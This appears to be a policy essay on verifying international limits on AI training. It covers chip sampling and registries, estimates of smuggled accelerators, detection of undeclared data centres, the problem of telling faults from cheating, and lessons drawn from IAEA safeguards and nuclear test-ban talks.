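The inspector therefore has two jobs that call for different samples. She should take a handful of chips apart as thoroughly as possible to look for a common flaw, and quickly compare thousands with a reference chip to look for any that the host altered later. Like a template check on a warhead, this comparison depends on a genuine reference. Random sampling protects against a dishonest host much better than against a dishonest manufacturer.

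### Whose list the inspector uses

Sampling also requires a complete list of the host's chips. If a host declares 10 million clean chips and keeps 10,000 others in an unmarked building, the inspector could examine every chip on the list and find nothing wrong. Warhead verification has the same problem, because a state could keep undeclared warheads in a bunker.

For chips, a partial remedy is to draw the sample from the factory's list instead of the host's. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. The inspector names a serial number, and whoever owns that chip has to produce it. A chip in a secret data centre is then as likely to be picked as any other, and its owner has to reveal it or explain its absence. The same formula applies, with M as the number of missing chips. If 11,700 H100 equivalents out of 20 million had disappeared, about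 3,900 requests would give a 90 per cent chance of asking for at least one of them.

Avellar and Grunewald describe a version for American export controls. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office, so bringing it back from another country in time would carry some risk. They rate the method as highly effective, but nobody uses it yet, and it needs a central registry of chips and owners that does not exist. American export records show what companies have shipped, not what is in a given building now. Staff receiving the chip would also have to recognise a replica, or a different chip with the right number on it.

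A registry could in principle start with the next chip off the production line. Chips already in use are harder to list, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many there are. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for B300 sales in the third quarter of 2025 runs from about 461,000 to 638,000, a difference of 177,000 chips. A run of 10^26 operations could be completed in 100 days with 4,600 of them. An inspector who compared public estimates of production with a state's declaration would therefore miss a violation many times larger than the smallest one she needs to catch, so she would need the manufacturers' own records.

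### Chips that have already disappeared

Smuggling estimates give a sense of how many chips such a list might miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3 per cent of the world total and roughly a third of China's computing power. Even the low estimate is 25 times the number needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 operations.

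The estimate combines two methods. One adds up the chips in cases from indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody noticed. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell. The methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which agree fairly well.

Both depend on guesses, though. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of the smuggling, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. About nine-tenths of the documented total comes from two cases, the alleged Super Micro scheme and the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia accelerators, of which Nvidia itself counted about 86,000. No court has ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the missing chips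 may never have reached China.

Evidence from later in 2026 supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 B300 servers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the central figure, in the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. With the usual eight chips each, those servers could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about 45 days.

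This evidence shows that a manufacturer and an exporting government can lose track of hundreds of thousands of chips. It doesn't prove that China could hide the same chips from a treaty inspector. Selling the chips inside China is legal, so Chinese officials may be able to find many of them, and a treaty that gave China something in return might persuade it to declare them. If an inspector asked to see about 70 chips picked at random from a complete factory list, the sample would probably include one of the smuggled chips. The inspector would then have to decide whether it was an old smuggled chip or part of a new violation. An amnesty for owners who declared their chips by a certain date would make that decision easier.

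### Finding a data centre nobody declared

Sampling from the factory's list also misses chips that were never on it. To guard against secret production, Baker would put instruments on chip-making machines, monitor what leaves the factories, and track sales of materials and equipment to look for undeclared plants. At declared data centres, inspectors would count the chips, search for hidden rooms and watch the exits in case staff moved chips during the visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds a check on electricity use. A site that draws more power than its declared chips should need may contain undeclared ones.

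Inspectors have to find an undeclared site from outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite images, heat, electricity use, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers as possible ways to detect one. It also describes how a state could evade each method. The state could build underground and pump the heat into a lake, put the data centre inside a power station, buy through shell companies, or use older or domestically made chips.

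How well these methods work depends on the size of the site. Chips are easier to find than warheads, which can sit in a bunker without using power. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, and a data centre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips. A site with 11,700 H100s would need about 16 megawatts, as much as 13,000 average American homes, and would produce the same amount of heat. A site for a run of 10^25 operations would need only about 1.6 megawatts, which many ordinary factories and office complexes use.

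The limit that makes sampling expensive thus also makes secret sites hard to find. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work warns that monitoring large data centres gives cheats a reason to spread training across many small ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is more hopeful about states that have only a small secret site. It predicts that they would do forbidden research there but prefer the large monitored clusters for the final training, which takes far more computing power. Inspectors could then look for the results of the secret research in the training code that the host submits.

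## Judging doubtful results, and what safeguards and test bans offer

A warhead exercise produces so few results that experts can discuss every doubtful one. Field Test 34 involved 72 objects, and the bubble-detector experiment compared a handful of metal stacks. A system for checking AI chips would produce results far faster than anyone could discuss them. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, even with sparse random sampling.

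Suppose the system makes a million checks a day and wrongly reports a mismatch once in a million checks. A host that obeyed every rule would still set off about one alarm a day. If a host broke the rules once in a year and the system caught it, that alarm would be one of about 366. An inspector with no other evidence who blamed every alarm on a fault would be right 99.7 per cent of the time.

### Fault or cheating

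A mismatch between the host's data and its hashes could come from a secret attempt to evade the rules, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in a chip's memory, or checking software that misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. The checks lose much of their power to deter if the host can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement soon collapses if the inspector treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya illustrates the danger of overreacting with the intelligence agencies that concluded too confidently that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

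Repeating a check removes some false alarms. A second run will probably clear the mismatch if a temporary fault in the inspector's machine caused it. The mismatch will remain if the fault occurred in the host's chip during the original work, because the hash records a wrong answer that no working machine will reproduce. A bug in the checking software will also cause the same mismatch each time.

The parties could instead judge the number of mismatches. If tests showed that honest data centres averaged one a day, and the faults were independent, six or more in a day would happen by chance about once every four and a half years. The parties could make six the threshold for a formal investigation. In practice it would have to be higher, because one failing chip can cause many mismatches. A host could also cheat a few times a day without reaching the threshold. This would hardly help it train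 a large model, but it could matter under a rule about how models are used, since a single answer might help someone build a weapon. Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a banned purpose the hardest violation to detect.

### The cheat who wants to stay hidden

The inspector does have one advantage, because a state that wants to keep the benefits of an agreement while breaking it has to avoid being caught. Cryptographers call such an opponent a covert adversary, an idea Cankaya takes from Aumann and Lindell. Unlike an open attacker, which can try as often as it likes, a covert adversary loses if it is caught even once. It is deterred if p × C > G, where p is the chance of detection, C is the cost of getting caught and G is the expected gain from cheating.

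The attribution problem weakens this deterrent. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, the host's loss from being caught has to be only about 1.1 times its gain from cheating to deter it. If the host can explain away nine out of ten detections as malfunctions, its chance of being held responsible falls to 9 per cent, and the loss has to be about 11 times the gain.

Cankaya acknowledges that a state could build a replica of the monitoring system and practise on it in secret until an attack worked reliably. The attack would still have to get past every layer at once, each time the state used it. More fundamentally, G might be enormous. If a government believed that one secret model would give it a lasting lead over its rivals, few penalties would be large enough to deter it.

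A Carnegie Endowment (2010) response in a debate on abolishing nuclear weapons agrees that verification has historically worked much better than enforcement. It discusses a proposal to have the International Court of Justice settle compliance disputes instead of the UN Security Council, where politics can block a decision. However, it doubts that the court would be quick or effective enough.

### Steps between an alarm and an accusation

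Cankaya wants the parties to test the system before they rely on it, to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. They would also agree on a series of steps for reliably determining whether an alarm came from error or malice, with each step involving more disclosure and investigation than the last. Cankaya has not worked out these steps and asks readers what the field could learn from nuclear, chemical and biological inspections.

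The IAEA offers a model for handling doubtful results. As Baker describes it, inspectors who find a significant inconsistency usually start by asking the state to explain it. They can then request more information, repeat their measurements or ask for more access than usual. If the matter is serious enough, the agency reports it to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The agency only has to show that it cannot verify the state's compliance, not that the state has diverted material. In practice, though, it seems to wait for fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

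A similar series for AI might start by repeating the check on other machines. The host could then supply more of its stored data, let inspectors remove the chip for testing, and finally allow interviews with staff. But each step puts more of the host's secrets at risk, so an honest host may refuse for the same reason as a guilty one. The IAEA's rule helps because states know in advance what a refusal may lead to. The agency can go to the Security Council over a blocked special investigation, and has done so, although it does not report every refusal.

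### Three inspections or seven

No procedure can remove all doubt, so governments have to decide how much to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this decision when they negotiated a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so American negotiators wanted the right to visit the sites of some suspicious events each year. Soviet leaders saw these visits as an opportunity for spying.

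Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* and the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* record how the offers changed:

| Date | American position on yearly inspections | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | Inspections still necessary | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10, according to the American negotiator Arthur Dean | 2 to 4, which Soviet officials believed Dean had offered |
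| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Ready to settle for a ban that left out underground tests | None |

The confusion in late 1962 came from two informal conversations without an interpreter. Dean's aide confirmed the higher figures, but Soviet negotiators kept referring to the lower ones.

American officials once insisted that science should determine the number of inspections. A document from the Eisenhower Library, which the human-rights group ICAAD has put online, rejects a quota based on "a purely political decision". By January 1963 the chief American negotiator, William Foster, was less sure. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet side asked for the exact relationship between the numbers of seismic stations, unidentified events and inspections. Foster doubted that there was an exact relationship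 and said that political judgments came into play. The Soviet envoy Nikolai Fedorenko replied that the Americans had already halved their figure, and that this showed it had never had any foundation.

Foster did argue against three inspections on practical grounds, because the United States would have to save one until almost the end of each year, leaving only two for the rest of it. But simple arithmetic does not justify choosing either three or seven. If 70 events in a year remained unidentified and one of them was a secret test, three random inspections would have a 4 per cent chance of finding it and seven would have a 10 per cent chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious events, but how much better would have depended on the evidence in each case.

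There was real technical uncertainty about what the Soviet Union could hide. The State Department's *Memorandum for the File* records Foster's estimate that, under the system he proposed, the Soviet Union could probably hide explosions of up to 1 kiloton in granite, 2 in limestone and 10 to 20 in tuff, a soft volcanic rock. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued at the time that by asking for only seven inspections, Washington had tacitly admitted that few were necessary.

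The talks failed over more than a difference of four inspections. In *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12*, President Kennedy's science adviser called the number the principal issue, but worried that the United States had no clear position on many other important ones. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the January talks describes ten meetings on procedures and seismic stations, after which the Soviet side ended the talks with substantive differences remaining. In July, Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet offer of inspections. The treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where violations were easier to detect, but did not ban underground tests.

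### Who decides what is adequate

Daley uses the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that "adequate" verification is a political settlement. Technical evidence limits which standards are plausible, because instruments have detection limits and evasion takes resources. Within those limits, governments decide how much risk to accept, and opponents of an agreement can exploit any remaining doubt.

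Daley's example is cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber. The method was real, but nobody knew how well it would work, because that depended on the rock, the construction and the other signs the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and said that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how hard the deception would be and what the cheat would lose if caught.

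The IAEA has made similar choices. Baker reports that it aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material, and treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a weapon. Critics say quantities like this are two to eight times too high. If they are right, a state could divert enough for a bomb without reaching the amount inspectors aim to detect.

An AI agreement would need similar figures for the smallest secret run that matters, the chance of detecting it and the time allowed for detection. Daley expects some objections to expose real flaws and others to be political attacks presented as engineering requirements. To help tell them apart, he suggests testing proposed evasion methods under assumptions the parties agree on beforehand, with disclosed funding, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. A panel that both sides trusted would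 handle the sensitive tests. This would make it harder to reopen the same technical argument whenever a deal was close, though the parties would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### A finding that comes too late

Even a correct finding may come too late to matter. Daley points out that if inspectors prove a violation after the host has trained and copied the model, they have provided information but no warning.

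The IAEA checks nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. A state that diverts plutonium still has to make it into a bomb, which gives other governments some time to respond, whereas a finished AI model can be used at once. Inspectors can also recover missing plutonium, at least in principle, but they cannot be sure that a host has deleted every copy of a model.

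Investigations can take much longer than a training run. In its report for 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with its strongest type of agreement had undeclared nuclear material or activities. Most of these evaluations were not accusations, but they show how slowly an international agency may reach a conclusion. A year-long AI investigation could outlast three 100-day training runs.

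Daley therefore wants checks during training, a quick way to challenge a suspicious result, and penalties that start small, such as extra inspections or the loss of access to the other side's markets. The parties could also agree to pause a run while they investigate it. Similarly, the IAEA sometimes has a plant stop a process line so that inspectors can count the material again. Automatic pauses would work only if false alarms were rare, because a host with one false alarm a day would never finish a run if each alarm stopped it for a day.

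### Baker's case for qualified optimism

Warhead confirmation has been used in practice less than any other part of nuclear verification. Baker drew instead on safeguards, the American and Russian missile treaties and the nuclear test bans. In each of these three areas, the strongest system in wide use had no known major failure.

Baker then listed the objections that negotiators had raised, including spying, cost, disruption, lost competitiveness and national sovereignty. Baker found that nuclear systems had faced objections similar to or worse than the main ones likely to arise over AI, and had still worked. For example, inspectors have worked close to secret centrifuges. The direct cost of chip inspections also looks manageable.

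This conclusion depends on secure methods of inspecting hardware and on an initial system that states can expand when they have the political will. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors at first, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before they accepted inspections of long-range missiles.

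Baker also lists differences between the two cases:

- States negotiated nuclear agreements after they had seen what the weapons could do, whereas some of the risks from AI were still speculative when Baker wrote in 2023.
- Uranium enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect, and AI has no obvious equivalent.
- Nuclear inspectors have never had to verify what a computer was used for.
- A few companies control the supply of advanced chips, while sources of uranium and nuclear plants are more widely spread. This makes chips easier to track.

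The record of success is less impressive than it sounds because few states have tested these systems by trying to cheat. Baker knows of only one state, Iran, that has pursued a nuclear weapons programme under the IAEA's strongest type of agreement. The three missile treaties with the most extensive checks have led to one allegation of serious secret cheating, which the United States made against Russia 26 years after the treaty in question took effect. The small number of attempts may mean that the checks deterred cheating, but it may also mean that most states that accept strict inspections do not plan to cheat.

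### Declarations, seals and samples

The IAEA's safeguards are probably the closest working precedent for monitoring data centres, since they cover civilian plants that a state could misuse. Each state declares its nuclear facilities and keeps accounts of the material in them. Inspectors check these accounts by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and taking samples for laboratory analysis. They also check that buildings match their declared plans. Seals and cameras let inspectors rely on an earlier count if nobody has touched the material since.

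Nuclear inspectors have to check for two kinds of cheating, since a state might take a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many. To detect the first, they make quick, rough measurements of a large number of containers. To detect the second, they measure a smaller random sample very precisely. A chip inspector would similarly need a large sample for quick comparisons and a small one for thorough examination.

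Even false declarations can be useful, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but its stated use in the shipping documents was acid filtration. Deliveries had also stopped after the destruction of a building that the agency later concluded was very likely a secret reactor. A dishonest data centre host would likewise have to keep many records consistent, including those of chip purchases, electricity bills, repairs and network traffic.

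Seals transfer less well, because an intact seal on a server does not show what its accelerators have been doing.

Environmental sampling has no good equivalent for AI chips. Inspectors wipe a cloth over a surface and send it to a laboratory, which can find particles of nuclear material long after the work has stopped. At three suspected sites in Iran, such samples contained processed uranium that the government struggled to explain. Once the host has wiped a chip's memory, the chip looks much the same whatever it computed. A tamper-proof log could provide the missing evidence, but unlike uranium dust, which settles on surfaces without anyone's cooperation, it has to be installed before the violation.

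### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Inspectors learned only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War that the country had come close to building nuclear weapons while under IAEA safeguards. Part of the secret programme was in buildings next to the ones the agency inspected.

The inspectors had largely done the job states had given them, which was to check declared facilities. Baker collects several explanations for why negotiators left such a large gap. They expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants. They thought most states could not build a complete nuclear fuel industry alone. They also believed governments would never accept inspections of undeclared sites, and they had no good way to find such sites anyway.

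The discovery changed what states would accept. Rafael Grossi, who later became the agency's director general, said in 2015 that "what Chernobyl was to safety, Iraq was to safeguards". The agency began using powers it already had, including environmental sampling. It also negotiated the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which states declare more of their activities and let inspectors visit many more places at short notice. Inspectors can ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country, although the state may offer an alternative if it cannot provide access. The agency still relies heavily on national intelligence agencies for tips on where to look.

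An AI agreement could repeat the original mistake if it covered only declared data centres. Its negotiators might assume that a dangerous training run will always need a huge, visible site, as nuclear negotiators assumed that few states could build their own fuel industry. That assumption is risky because training methods are improving fast. Baker recommends giving the inspecting agency flexible powers from the start. The Additional Protocol needed separate approval from each state, and more than two decades later many had still not adopted it.

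### Combining weak evidence

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. The agency compares what the state reports with what inspectors find and with information from other sources, such as the press or other governments. This method suits the attribution problem well. A mismatched hash by itself may be a fault, but it is more worrying if the site was also using too much electricity and an engineer has reported secret work there.

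Krawec rates three of the tools for use with AI:

| IAEA tool | AI version | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A searchable collection of public information, updated twice a day | A database of news, research, company announcements and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports that go beyond a state's obligations | Extra disclosures by AI companies about computing use, misuse and outside audits | Medium |
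| A complete list of the nuclear material at a site | A confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

The ratings describe how easily someone could set up each tool, not how well it would detect cheating. A public database is easy to start because nobody needs a government's permission, but a state can keep a secret project out of the press. The inventory would provide much stronger evidence, but Krawec rates it low because it requires an international body with the power to demand it, and none exists.

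### The scientists who tested before the treaty

States agreed on a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests in 1996. An international Group of Scientific Experts had spent the previous two decades developing and testing ideas for verifying such a ban, and the treaty adopted many of them. Governments could therefore argue about a system whose performance scientists had already studied.

Test-ban negotiators had seen the need for such work much earlier. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference, an unofficial meeting on arms control, proposed sealed automatic seismic stations to monitor a ban. Kennedy's science adviser warned that the stations would not replace inspections, because too little was known about earthquakes in the Soviet Union. In January 1963, Foster told the Soviet side that better data on how seismic waves travel would reduce the number of unidentified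 events, which affected how many inspections Washington would need.

The same approach could reduce false alarms from AI chips. Two governments could run identical programs on the same kinds of accelerator for several months, record every mismatch and find its cause. Each fault they learned to recognise would be one fewer reason to demand access to a data centre. This should be easier than seismic research, because each side could run millions of trials at home and compare the results, without waiting for an earthquake or setting off an explosion.

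Lucid Computing's testbed is a small start, but it is one company's project, whereas the Group of Scientific Experts benefited from an established arms-control process. Daley suggests AI researchers could begin with parallel national or unofficial exercises.

The test-ban system uses about 300 stations around the world to detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the ocean, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles. Analysts can estimate where the particles came from by running a model of the winds backwards. The stations detected all six of North Korea's known tests. The treaty has never taken effect, because several countries that must ratify it have not done so, but the stations operate anyway and member states receive the raw data and the analysis.

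Sharing raw data lets each government reach its own conclusion on its own computers, and Cankaya wants the same for AI. States were able to build the network without a treaty in force because the stations stand on the territory of willing hosts and pick up signals from everywhere else. A training run sends out no signal that distant stations could pick up.

### Which nuclear lessons researchers draw

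Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. They fall into four groups:

- Studies of the 1940s often look at the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and some researchers conclude that an AI agreement will fail if it locks in one country's lead.
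- Works on strategy adapt ideas such as deterrence, or treat advanced chips like the uranium and plutonium that weapons require.
- Works on international institutions often discuss an "IAEA for AI", though most of them also stress the model's limits.
- Works on domestic safety draw on the regulation of nuclear power stations, for example by making developers show that risks stay below a set level.

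Verification comes up often in this literature, but Hatz's account does not mention information barriers. The researchers mostly borrow from institutions and treaties and pay less attention to whether two rivals could trust the same instrument.

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives researchers a precise vocabulary and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also a useful lesson. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they are not evidence that AI verification will succeed.

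A newer paper, *Trust but Quantify* by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the verification rules in 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six features, including how many methods an agreement uses, how much access inspectors get and whether inspections happen automatically. START I scored highest, at 59, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions, which the researchers attribute mainly to the politics of the negotiations.

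The researchers found that treaties between Washington and Moscow had especially strong rules, because each side had the same reason and ability to demand them. This would favour an agreement between the United States and China over one with many members. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran fits the explanation poorly, since it scored 49 even though inspectors checked only Iran. The scores also depend on weights that the researchers chose at a two-day event, and they measure what a treaty allows, not how well it worked. The researchers expect reporting duties to be more feasible for AI than deep access to models and training data.

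### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences between nuclear technology and AI matter more than the similarities. They argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use, while the same AI system can help design a medicine or a poison. Private companies also lead AI development. In 2023, they built 51 notable models and governments built two. Once a developer has released a model openly, almost nothing can stop it from spreading.

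The line between civilian and military uses of nuclear technology is less clear than Klyman and Piliero suggest. Baker notes that a state can rearrange centrifuges that make reactor fuel to produce weapons material, which is why safeguards exist. Klyman and Piliero also accept that governments can control the chips needed to train the most advanced models. Their objection is therefore stronger against controls on trained models than against a limit on large training runs.

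Koonin, in a Hoover Institution paper, is more pessimistic about limits on development. He argues that because verification is difficult, enforcing such limits is fundamentally different from enforcing earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses. He also expects that states will follow their own interests and that the benefits of AI will make restraint politically hard to sustain. Better monitoring equipment could help with verification but would do little about the other two problems.

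Klyman and Piliero would rather regulate what states do with AI. One of their models is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other of dangerous naval manoeuvres. They suggest that states could announce large training runs in the same way, which is close to the agreement in Daley's example. But each navy could see the other's ships, whereas a government notified of one training run would still need a way to detect any that its rival had not announced.
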